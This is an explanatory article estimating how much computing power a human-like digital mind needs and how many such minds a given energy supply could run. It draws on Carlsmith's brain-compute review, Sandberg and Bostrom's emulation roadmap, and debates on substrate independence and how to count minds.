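# How much hardware a human-like mind needs, and how many digital minds that allows

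## The calculation and the quantities in it

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain's parts and their causal interactions closely enough to behave as that brain would, or an artificial system with human-like abilities that isn't copied from a biological brain. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but for decades philosophers and computer scientists have estimated how much computing power an emulation would need, and from that how many digital minds a given supply of computing power could run. These estimates affect how large we should expect the future population might become, and what share of the world's resources digital minds might one day have a claim to. The calculation is the same whether or not the minds would be conscious.

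The usual estimate divides the computing available by the computing that one mind needs:

N = f × P × η / C

- N is the number of minds running at the same moment.
- P is the total power available, in watts (joules per second).
- f is the fraction of that power that goes to running minds, as opposed to growing food, heating houses or streaming video.
- η (the Greek letter eta) is the efficiency of the hardware: how many operations, or elementary steps of computation, it performs per joule of energy.
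- C is the compute per mind: how many operations per second it takes to run one human-like mind at the speed of a living person.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses this formula to work out how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy could support, and takes 10^12 operations per joule as a realistic value of η for AI hardware in 2026. Suppose a data centre draws one gigawatt (10^9 watts) and uses all of it to run minds, so that f is 1. At Sharma's value of η, it performs 10^21 operations per second. If C is 10^15, the data centre runs a million minds, each drawing a kilowatt. If C is 10^18, the same data centre runs a thousand minds, each drawing a megawatt.

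By Sharma's figures, data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024. That percentage is too high a value for f, because cooling and power conversion take part of the electricity and most of the computing has nothing to do with AI. Sharma assumes that AI accounts for 5% to 30% of the computing. That leaves about 2 × 10^21 to 10^22 operations per second, enough for roughly 200,000 to a million minds if C is 10^16, Sharma's central value. (Sharma seems to count cooling twice, once here and once in η, but a factor of 1.3 is small compared with the other uncertainties.) Sharma calls these units brain-equivalents. Each is an amount of computing equal to an assumed value of C, and the term doesn't imply that any mind is running.

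The value of η depends on the precision of the operations being counted. Sharma lists about 6 × 10^10 operations per joule for El Capitan, an American supercomputer that works with 64-bit numbers, and about 4 × 10^13 for the advertised peak of an Nvidia chip working with 4-bit numbers. Much of that gap comes from the lower precision, and a 4-bit operation does less than a 64-bit one. C and η must therefore refer to the same kind of operation. An estimate that takes C from a model using high-precision arithmetic and η from a chip's peak 4-bit figure will overstate the number of minds.

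### Minds at once and lives over time

The formula gives a population at an instant. Many writers on the long-term future want a different total, the number of lives that could ever take place, and for that the calculation changes to

lives = total operations available / operations per lifetime

where the operations per lifetime are C multiplied by the number of seconds the mind lives through. A hundred years is about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so with C at 10^15 a century-long life takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. The one-gigawatt data centre performs about 3 × 10^30 operations in a century, which is enough for a million such lives. Here the two totals agree, but only because each life lasts exactly as long as the period. If each mind lives for one year and a new one then takes its place, the same machine hosts a hundred million lives in the century and still never runs more than a million at once.

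Such turnover is a real possibility for software. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that a fully formed copy of the newest version can immediately replace a deleted mind, so economic pressure could push towards frequent deletion of obsolete minds. They think that merely continuing present software practices could produce extremely large numbers of short lives. The number of lives would then depend partly on how often minds are deleted, so the number of years lived is a steadier quantity for comparing futures.

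In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) separately estimates carrying capacity, in lives per century, and duration, then multiplies them. For digital minds around the Sun, he estimates about 10^23 lives per century for about 10^7 centuries, or 10^30 lives in total. The number of lives per century equals the population only if everyone lives to a hundred, a tolerable approximation for humans but arbitrary for programs.

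Confusing the two totals can make compatible estimates seem wildly at odds. Sharma estimates that a civilisation using a star's whole output for computing could run about 4 × 10^22 brain-equivalents. Newberry cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could hold at least 10^58 digital lives, which is more than 10^35 times as many. The figures do not conflict, because Sharma counts minds at one moment around one star with 2026 hardware, while Bostrom counts lives over the entire future, up to known physical limits.

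### Running a mind faster or slower

The definition of C sets the mind's speed to that of a living person, but a program can run faster or slower. Subjective time, the time a mind experiences, can therefore differ from clock time. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware, because processors cycle millions of times faster than neurons fire.

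A mind at one tenth of human speed needs one tenth of the operations per second, and so one tenth of the power. With C at 10^15 and Sharma's efficiency, that means 100 watts in place of a kilowatt. But the mind then takes ten calendar years to live through one subjective year, and over those ten years it uses as many operations as a full-speed mind uses in one: about 3 × 10^22, at a cost of roughly 8,800 kilowatt-hours. On ordinary hardware, where an operation costs the same energy however slowly the operations follow each other, speed drops out of the price of a subjective year altogether. (Reversible computers, which compute without discarding information, are an exception.)

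Slowing all the minds down therefore lets more of them be alive at once. At a thousandth of human speed, the gigawatt data centre would hold a billion minds, but they would live through the same total subjective time as the original million, so a headcount means little without a stated speed. Shulman and Bostrom hold that subjective time is the correct measure of things like the well-being a mind gains from a longer life. On that view, the data centre's useful output is a million subjective years per calendar year, however its operators divide them up.

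Cost stops being proportional to speed at very high and very low speeds. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulations, thinks the proportionality probably holds for at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. Beyond some point, each further gain in speed costs more than the last, as Shulman and Bostrom also expect. At the slow end, the limit comes from memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, because the contents of the brain take up the same space at any speed. Once a mind runs so slowly that memory is its main expense, slowing it further saves almost nothing. The formula for N has no term for memory, an omission that matters for very large populations of very slow minds.

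### The brain in a few numbers

Most estimates of C start from the human brain, the one working example. The brain's signalling cells, called neurons, communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a neuron's long output fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it usually triggers the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long review for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, collects the basic figures.

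A human brain has 86 billion neurons, give or take eight billion, and a similar number of other cells. A neuron has on average 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, for a total of 10^14 to 10^15. The synapse count is less certain than the neuron count because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

Carlsmith prefers an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second per neuron, mainly because higher rates would require too much energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that an average of even 1.8 would use more power than the whole brain normally consumes, which is about 20 watts. Several older estimates of C used an average of 100 spikes per second, a rate that some neurons can exceed.

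Newberry calculates his digital populations by dividing the available power by the wattage of a brain, without counting operations. One per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth would support 140 trillion minds. (His text gives 20 watts per brain, but a footnote divides by 12; with 20 the answer would be about 85 trillion.) This method assumes a value for the ratio C/η, because it supposes that future computers will run a mind on as little energy as a brain uses. That would require hardware fifty times as efficient as Sharma's 2026 value if C is 10^15, and fifty thousand times as efficient if C is 10^18.

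### Why a brain has no FLOP/s rating

Computer engineers usually state computing speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. FLOP/s doesn't measure how much data a computer can hold or how quickly it can move that data to where it is needed, and in brain modelling these are often the tighter constraints. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the synapses, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. In his estimates, Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep the arithmetic units busy.

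For a chip, one can multiply the number of arithmetic units by the clock rate, but a brain has neither. One can count the arrival of a spike at a synapse as one operation or as a hundred. Modeling the chemistry inside the cell gives a vastly larger number, and nothing in the tissue determines which count is right. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until one says what the brick bridge has to do and how closely it must resemble the steel one.

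Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform, given the right software. This is a more modest question than asking for the minimum, because showing that one amount is enough doesn't require showing that a smaller amount would fail. If C is a sufficient amount in this sense, then at least N minds would fit, and more efficient programs might allow more. Carlsmith considers only performance and deliberately leaves out consciousness, moral status and whether a program would be the same person as a particular human. Emulating particular people requires more than matching their performance, because the program must also resemble the brain in how it works. The compute needed then depends on the level of detail, meaning the finest scale of brain activity that the model has to represent.

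This is why C is the least certain factor in the formula. World energy use is well measured, and the fraction f is a matter of choice. Efficiency may improve enormously, but engineers can measure it on existing machines, and for ordinary hardware it is capped by the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release. Nobody can measure C, so published estimates vary widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports estimates from 10^12 to 10^28, and Carlsmith mentions one of 4 × 10^29, from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, for a real-time simulation of the brain down to its molecules. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* alone quotes about 10^14 operations per second, based on scaling up from the retina, and 10^16 to 10^17, based on the number of synapses and how often they are active.

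These numbers don't all deserve equal weight, and some are estimates of different things. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. Sharma uses a range of 10^15 to 10^17, which looks too confident given that Carlsmith's range of plausible estimates, 10^13 to 10^17, is a hundred times wider.

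C enters the formula one for one: ten times more compute per mind means ten times fewer minds. Here is the same gigawatt, at 10^12 operations per joule, for values of C that Carlsmith's judgement leaves open:

| C (operations per second) | Power per mind | Minds on one gigawatt | Operations in 100 subjective years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10 watts | 100 million | 3 × 10^22 |
| 10^15 | 1 kilowatt | 1 million | 3 × 10^24 |
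| 10^18 | 1 megawatt | 1,000 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 10^21 | 1 gigawatt | 1 | 3 × 10^30 |

In the first row, a 2026 computer runs a mind on half the power a brain uses, while in the last row one mind takes up the whole data centre.

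## Deciding what must be reproduced to have one mind

The values of C in that table differ by a factor of a hundred million. Most of the difference comes from what the estimator decides the program has to reproduce. It might have to do the things people do, be a particular person, or have experiences like ours. These targets are easy to confuse because a living human meets all three. A program could meet one without meeting the others, and each may need a different C.

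### Performance, a particular person, or experience

If the target is performance, only the results matter. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. People sort the list using slow, general-purpose conscious thought, although their neurons could probably do it quickly if they were wired for the task. Sandberg concludes that the brain shows only that some system can do the work with the resources the brain uses. Other systems might do the same mental work with far less, so a C taken from the brain may be much too high for this target.

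Copying a particular person is more demanding. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. A diary holds far less information than its writer's brain. The report calls such a model a simulation, not an emulation, because it matches the outputs without reproducing the causes inside the brain.

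Emulating a particular person may take no more computing power than emulating a generic one. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) distinguishes an emulation with the full range of normal human behaviour from one that resembles a certain brain more than any other. At the same level of detail, the two should need the same computing power, because a synapse takes as much arithmetic whether its strength comes from a scan or from a list of typical values. But if the differences between people lie in finer detail than a generic mind requires, copying a particular person will take a more detailed model and more computing power.

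Sandberg and Bostrom note that a conscious emulation, unlike the other two targets, requires the assumption that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials (multiple realizability). Many who accept this assumption think that experience depends on fairly detailed features of how the brain's neurons are organised. On that view, a program that needs little computation and matches human performance by other means might have no experiences, and the relevant C is that of a fairly detailed emulation. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is more sceptical, and concludes that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If some kinds of hardware can't have experiences at all, no value of C is high enough for a conscious mind on that hardware.

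Suppose matching a person's performance takes 10^14 operations per second and copying a person takes 10^18. The gigawatt data centre from the previous section could then run ten million artificial workers or a thousand copied people. Either number could be a correct answer to how many minds the data centre can run.

### The roadmap's levels of detail

Anyone copying a brain also has to decide how much detail to include. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, adapted from a scheme the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Level 1 treats the brain as a set of functional modules, level 2 treats it as a network of connected regions, and level 11 includes quantum effects. Sandberg and Bostrom give no compute figures for these three levels. The table below lists the other eight, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

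| Level | What the model adds | Items to update | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes, changing synapses | 10^15 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels along each neuron | 10^16 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
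| 6. Metabolism | Concentrations of small molecules and neurotransmitters | 10^18 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteins | Protein concentrations and gene activity | 10^19 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins are joined together | 10^20 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Location of complexes | Where in the cell they sit | 10^21 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | Position and motion of every molecule | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

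Each FLOP/s figure is the number of parts multiplied by the operations each part needs per time step and the number of steps per second. At level 5, a model divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments, short stretches within which the voltage is nearly uniform. With 1,000 operations per compartment per step and 10,000 steps per second, the total is 10^22 FLOP/s. At level 4, the roadmap assumes ten operations per connection, which should give 10^19, so its figure of 10^18 looks like a mistake. Sandberg later estimated that one compartment needs 1.2 million operations per second, so 10^15 of them would need about 10^21, a tenth of the roadmap's figure for level 5. These tenfold differences are small compared with the gaps between levels.

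Memory and compute rise at different rates as a brain simulation becomes more detailed. Going from a spiking model to an electrophysiological one takes only a quarter more memory but ten thousand times as much computation.

### What evidence would show that a level is needed

A brain model can leave out detail below some level only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that its larger parts behave in a way that doesn't depend on the details of the smaller ones. Computers have this property, so one can reproduce a chip's logic without modelling the currents in its transistors. But nobody can predict the large swirls in a turbulent fluid without simulating the small ones, and if the brain were like that at every scale, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

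Experimenters have changed an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron, which is some evidence that small events in the brain can have large effects. But the brain works despite being full of random noise. An emulation therefore only has to behave as the original might have behaved with different noise, rather than predict exactly what the original would have done.

The case for modelling individual spikes, rather than just the average activity of groups of neurons, is based on speed and timing. People recognise what they see faster than neurons could convey it through average firing rates. Some synapses also grow stronger or weaker depending on which of two spikes came first, with a precision of under five milliseconds. But Sandberg and Bostrom say the evidence that timing is essential is incomplete. If a model of average group activity perceived and learned as well as an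 animal, that would be good evidence that a model doesn't need to include spikes.

Electrophysiology matters if the branches of a neuron compute on their own. Branches can combine their inputs in ways that make one cell act like a small network, and a model that treats the cell as a single point misses this. But adding biological detail doesn't always make a model's behaviour more realistic. The classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks a neuron's ion currents, takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. Izhikevich's simplified model takes 13, and by his own count it can reproduce slightly more of the features of real firing. Researchers could test whether the detail is needed by replacing simple neurons with detailed ones in the same simulated circuit and checking whether the timing of the spikes changes.

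Chemistry matters mainly for learning. An emulation whose synapses never changed would be unable to form new long-term memories and would be, in the roadmap's words, "a severely confused mind". About 200 chemicals help change the strength of synapses, though many may be duplicate ways of carrying out a few core functions. Sandberg and Bostrom think a handful of variables per synapse probably covers most of what experimenters observe. If no small set of variables could reproduce the experimental results, a model would have to include the chemical network.

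Long-term learning also involves switching genes on and off, which is the main reason to simulate proteins. The roadmap's figure for this level is probably too high, at least for the slow processes, because it assumes updating every protein concentration 10,000 times a second, while gene activity changes over minutes or hours. Updating the concentrations once a second would take 10^22 FLOP/s, no more than simulating electrophysiology. Less computation may also be enough below the protein level. Some synapses contain so few molecules of a given kind that chance decides whether a reaction starts, but a random number generator with the right statistics might work as well as tracking the molecules.

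An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, though later ones could mostly run on levels 4 and 5 once people had learned what to leave out. Fiala thought that capturing an individual brain takes at least level 4 and probably level 6 or finer. The group was small (the roadmap thanks thirteen participants), and a range of levels 4 to 6 still leaves C anywhere between 10^18 and 10^25.

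The question hasn't become much clearer since. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and that experts disagree about whether modeling neurons is enough or whether individual molecules must be modeled too. They think only experiments can settle this, and recommend starting with three small animals, the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Researchers would record neural activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual, then test which of these a model needs to behave like the animal.

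### Leaving out parts of the brain

Several arguments suggest that much of the brain could be left out. One is that a good deal of it regulates breathing and heartbeat, responds to hormones and controls muscles, and a mind in a data centre has no body that needs this. But people deprived of sensation and movement begin to show mental deficits within days, so Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to need a simulated or robotic body to function for long. They estimate that a complete simulation of the body's muscles would take around 10^14 FLOP/s, and a convincing environment several times that. These would add little to a brain model that takes 10^18 FLOP/s or more. If C is only 10^15, they could increase the total by half, though a crude body and a simple virtual room would take much less computation.

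The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons. A few people are born without one, and some of them live fairly independent lives despite unsteady movement, slurred speech and often some cognitive difficulty. Leaving out the cerebellum would reduce C by far less than four fifths, however, because in the roadmap's method the computation required depends on the number of synapses. Most cerebellar neurons are tiny granule cells with only about four inputs each, compared with thousands for a typical neuron elsewhere.

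Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, usually in children, and many of the patients learn to talk, read and go to school. Half the cortex is therefore enough for a recognisable human mind, although patients typically have a weak arm and lose half their field of vision. Children's brains also reorganise after the operation. Deleting half of an adult emulation would probably destroy memories and skills that the remaining half lacked.

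Even if all these omissions worked, they might reduce the hardware needed by a factor of two or perhaps ten. Moving to an adjacent row of the table often changes the estimate more. The arguments for these omissions are also most useful when the goal is to reproduce a mind's performance, because copying a particular person leaves less freedom to omit parts.

### Adding more than neurons

A model of neurons and synapses may also leave out too much. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, signal to each other through waves of calcium and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. If this signalling is important and fine-grained, Sandberg and Bostrom expect it to increase memory needs at least tenfold. That estimate may reflect the old belief that glia greatly outnumber neurons. Newer counts find roughly equal numbers, which suggests that memory needs would come closer to doubling. Glial signals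 also take seconds, a thousand times longer than a spike, so a simulation can update them less often.

Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, which affects mood, learning and consciousness. The roadmap counts more than 200 and treats modelling them as probably crucial. Finding out what they all do will take a lot of laboratory work, but simulating them doesn't obviously need much computation. Dopamine from one synapse can spread about 20 micrometres and lasts around a tenth of a second, and a program can often simulate such broad, slow signals on a coarse grid.

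Reproducing molecular states would take far more computing power. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued that the brain's computing elements might be its individual protein molecules, which the roadmap translates into 10^23 FLOP/s. Sandberg calls this "a strong claim, to say the least". He notes that ordinary graphics chips can transcribe speech reasonably well, and that speech recognition, though a small part of what a brain does, is surely more than a hundred-billionth of it. The comparison suggests that matching a brain's performance takes less computing power than the molecular estimate, but it is little help in estimating what copying a person would take, because the chips don't recognise speech the way a brain does.

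The roadmap makes a better objection to an even larger estimate, 10^28 FLOP/s, which assumes that the protein tubes inside cells act as computers. If single cells had that much computing power, it would be hard to explain why animals evolved large brains, since neurons use so much energy.

*Is the mind a program?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against scale separation in the brain. Engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware, but evolution builds new mechanisms out of whatever is already there, whether neural, chemical or physical, so the brain's levels may be entangled. This is a good reason not to assume that only spikes matter, but it doesn't show that every molecule does, because scale separation can arise without a designer. For example, a laser's light follows simple large-scale laws even though it comes from the motions of countless atoms.

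*Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (Thagard, 2022) goes further and disputes substrate independence, the idea that thinking doesn't depend on any particular physical material. Thagard argues that any real system needs energy to process information, and that how it gets and uses energy depends on what it is made of. If so, the processing depends on the material too, and substrate independence is false.

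Thagard admits that this argument isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. He claims only that substrate independence fails in some important real cases. One of his examples is an estimate that a brain-sized neural network on conventional computers would draw half a gigawatt, compared with 20 watts for a brain.

As a limit on the number of minds, Thagard's energy argument is about efficiency. If each mind needs half a gigawatt, a one-gigawatt data centre can run two, which is very few but more than none. Thagard also reports that chips modelled on neurons are more efficient. He argues that speed matters too, since an animal that recognises predators too slowly gets eaten. A digital mind in a simulated world can avoid this problem if the world slows down with it.

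The philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons one by one with circuits that do the same job. The person behaves the same throughout and keeps saying that they are conscious, which suggests that the material doesn't matter. Thagard objects that the replacement probably wouldn't work, because chips are bigger than groups of neurons, run on a different timescale and need electricity where neurons need glucose. He compares them to artificial hearts, which surgeons first implanted in 1982 and still use only as temporary replacements. His objection shows that nobody should treat the thought experiment as if someone had carried it out. These are serious obstacles to putting chips in a living skull, but an emulation that runs entirely on a computer has no living neurons to fit in with.

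The remaining question is whether a simulated mind would have experiences. Thagard allows that some simulations might be conscious, but finds it equally plausible that they won't be, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet". Poczobut uses the passage as an epigraph in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, a Polish article on whether consciousness depends on its substrate. The usual reply is that some things do survive simulation. For example, a simulated calculator really adds. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like wetness or more like addition, and we can't settle that by counting operations.

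### Counting the minds in one machine

Even people who agree on C can disagree about how many minds a machine is running. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of one AI model on one cluster of chips that provides conversations for a hundred virtual friends. This could count as one mind, because there is one model, or as a hundred, one for each friend. Shiller cites recent work by Chalmers, Register and himself on how hard it is to tell such individuals apart. For his forecast, he counts the friends, as their users would.

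Counting each friend as a mind makes sense if a mind is something with its own memories and relationships. Each friend remembers a different person, and one can disappear while the others continue. But they all have the same underlying abilities and dispositions, and it seems odd to call two friends separate minds if they differ only by a few pages of stored text. The question remains even though the friends share a model, because sharing saves memory but each conversation still needs its own arithmetic.

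Many of these minds would also be idle most of the time. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, so hardware that can run one friend continuously could run 28 in turn. N would be one in this case, even though 28 friends exist, because it includes only minds running at the same moment.

Some systems may be more like minds than others. Shiller scores them from 1 to 3 on five traits: stable goals, a stable personality, the ability to deal with an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. He adds up the scores, squares the total because he thinks the traits reinforce each other, and divides by 225, the highest possible result. A virtual friend gets 14 points and counts as 0.87 of a full digital mind. Awkwardly, a system with the lowest score on every trait still counts as a ninth of a mind, so nine chatbots with hardly any of these traits add up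 to one full mind. The traits are about outward behaviour, so the score doesn't measure whether the system has experiences.

One can avoid these questions by measuring total computation, as the formula for N in effect does, and dividing by C to get a number of brain-equivalents. But Shiller points out that one then needs some idea of what the result means, and a hundred brain-equivalents could be a hundred people, one very large mind or no mind at all.

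Identical copies are even harder to count. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running in a second place. Suppose two computers run the same emulation from the same starting point with the same inputs. One could count two minds, because there are two physical processes and either could stop without the other, or one mind, because neither copy ever has a thought that the other lacks. The difference could matter in practice because engineers sometimes run a critical program on three computers at once and accept the majority answer. If identical copies count separately, doing this with an emulation would create three people.

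Copies with different inputs soon stop being identical. If a company runs a thousand copies of one employee on different jobs, their memories will differ within moments. Most people would probably count them as a thousand minds, though someone might see them as branches of a single person. Whichever view is right, the hardware needs C operations per second for every copy it runs separately, so N is the number of copies running. The number of distinct people among them could be anything from one to N.

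## Counting the brain's operations

Carlsmith estimates C mainly by counting the brain's working parts and estimating the arithmetic needed to do what each one does. He leaves out processes inside a cell unless they change the signals it sends. A neuron is full of chemistry that keeps it alive, but a simpler program that responds to the same inputs with the same signals could replace it without changing how the rest of the network behaves. This rule is reasonable for matching the brain's performance, but less safe for reproducing experience.

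The count has three terms:

C = signals arriving at synapses + each neuron's decision whether to fire + learning

### Spikes arriving at synapses

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed use average rates of up to 10 spikes per second, which would raise the upper figure to 10^16.

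A program can model an arriving spike with as little as one addition, because the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough, because the estimates he found for the precision of synapses and of a neuron's voltage are all below 8 bits. If he is right, one can fairly combine this C with a chip's efficiency at 8-bit arithmetic.

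The effect of a real synapse rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds as channels in the receiving cell open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs per spike for that curve. Carlsmith takes 100 FLOPs as his high figure, to leave room for other complications. Synapses are also unreliable and often release nothing when a spike arrives, but a program can imitate this with little computation by drawing a random number.

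### Each neuron's own arithmetic

Simulating the brain's neurons takes about as much computation as simulating its synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one. In this count, a synapse needs no operations while it is quiet, but a neuron's voltage changes all the time, and a program may have to update it a thousand times a second.

Carlsmith compares several models of the neuron. The simplest is the unit used in artificial neural networks, which adds up its inputs and replaces any negative total with zero. At one operation every 10 milliseconds, 10^11 such units need 10^13 FLOP/s. For the whole brain, Izhikevich's simplified spiking model, updated every millisecond, needs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, updated every tenth of a millisecond, needs about 10^17. Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley figure is more than the brain's performance requires.

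He takes the operation counts for the two spiking models from Izhikevich and says he hasn't verified them. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the Capabilities and Computational Costs of Neuron Models*, solved both models with several numerical methods, using time steps short enough to give accurate answers, and found that they needed about the same amount of computation. If so, much of the hundredfold gap between their counts comes from the choice of time step rather than from biology, and either the middle figure is too low or the top one is too high.

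A program may also not need to update every neuron at every step. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Carlsmith, suggests that it could collect a neuron's inputs over a stretch of time and then compute all the neuron's output spikes together. Sarpeshkar counts the operations needed to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model for one millisecond each time a neuron fires, and none between firings. At one spike per second, that lowers the most demanding model's operation count from 10^17 to about 10^14.

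The evidence that simple neuron models are good enough is mixed. A two-equation model predicted 96% of the spikes of a much more detailed model to within two milliseconds, but this only shows that the two models agree. In tests on living cortical cells in a dish, simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the spikes that were predictable at all. Many of these experiments inject current into the cell body, bypassing the branches where most inputs normally arrive. It is also unclear how much accuracy is enough. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation quite well without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

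### Learning

Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the count. He allows for anything from less than one FLOP to 100 FLOPs per arriving spike.

Slow changes should require little computation. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses appear or vanish over two weeks, so a program could use a great many operations on each event without adding much to the total. Changes in the strength of existing synapses happen faster. The classic rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The standard method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't wipe out old ones, and might multiply the computation by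 2 to 30. All of these fit within 100 FLOPs per spike if they are added to a simple model of the synapse.

Some training methods need far more computation because they track the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Carlsmith found nobody who believes the brain uses one. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording raised a more serious concern, that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are far more channels than synapses, so learning could take much more computation than any estimate based on counting spikes. All these figures are based on learning rules that scientists have already thought of, and nobody yet knows how the brain learns.

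Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as those from glia and neuromodulators, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely aimed. This omission is hardest to justify for electrical synapses, direct contacts through which current flows from one neuron to the next. They are much rarer than chemical synapses, but a program might have to update them every millisecond. If so, they would take as much computation as all the chemical synapses even if they were a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out largely because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

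### How the range arises

The table puts these inputs together. Where Carlsmith gives only a low and a high value, the middle column uses their approximate midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes per second at each | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Spikes arriving per second | 10^13 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| FLOPs per arriving spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
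| Cost of transmission (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 10^4 | 10^6 |
| Cost of 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| Learning, FLOPs per arriving spike | under 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of learning (FLOP/s) | under 10^13 | 10^15 | 10^17 |
| Total (FLOP/s) | about 2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith rounds this to 10^13 to 10^17. He admits that the low and high values are neither principled nor independent, because he began with one FLOP per arriving spike and then checked how much an extra factor of a hundred would cover.

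Suppose we change one input in the middle column to its high value and leave the others as they are. More synapses or a higher firing rate doubles or triples the total. Counting 100 FLOPs for each arriving spike quadruples it, and using the Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron multiplies it by more than thirty. Using the neuron model with the fewest FLOPs instead lowers the total by only a third, because the other two terms remain.

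How often the program updates each synapse matters even more than any of these inputs. If it has to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, 3 × 10^14 synapses need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s at just one FLOP per update. That is a hundred times the middle total, before adding anything for learning. Sandberg and Bostrom counted updates this way, which is the main reason their figure for a spiking network, 10^18, is so far above Carlsmith's 10^15, even though the two estimates describe much the same biology. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives seems reasonable for transmission, because there is nothing to compute between spikes if the synapse isn't changing. It is less obviously right for learning, since the chemistry that determines whether a synapse will strengthen continues after the spike has passed.

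Shorter time steps would raise the figure again. Neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. A model that updated the whole brain every ten microseconds would need a hundred times as many steps as one that updated it every millisecond, but few circuits are likely to need such short steps.

The count may also be too high. Groups of neurons often seem to carry the same information, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. Recordings suggest that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If a program could compute with those variables directly, it might need far fewer operations. Carlsmith says he would look into this first if he had more time.

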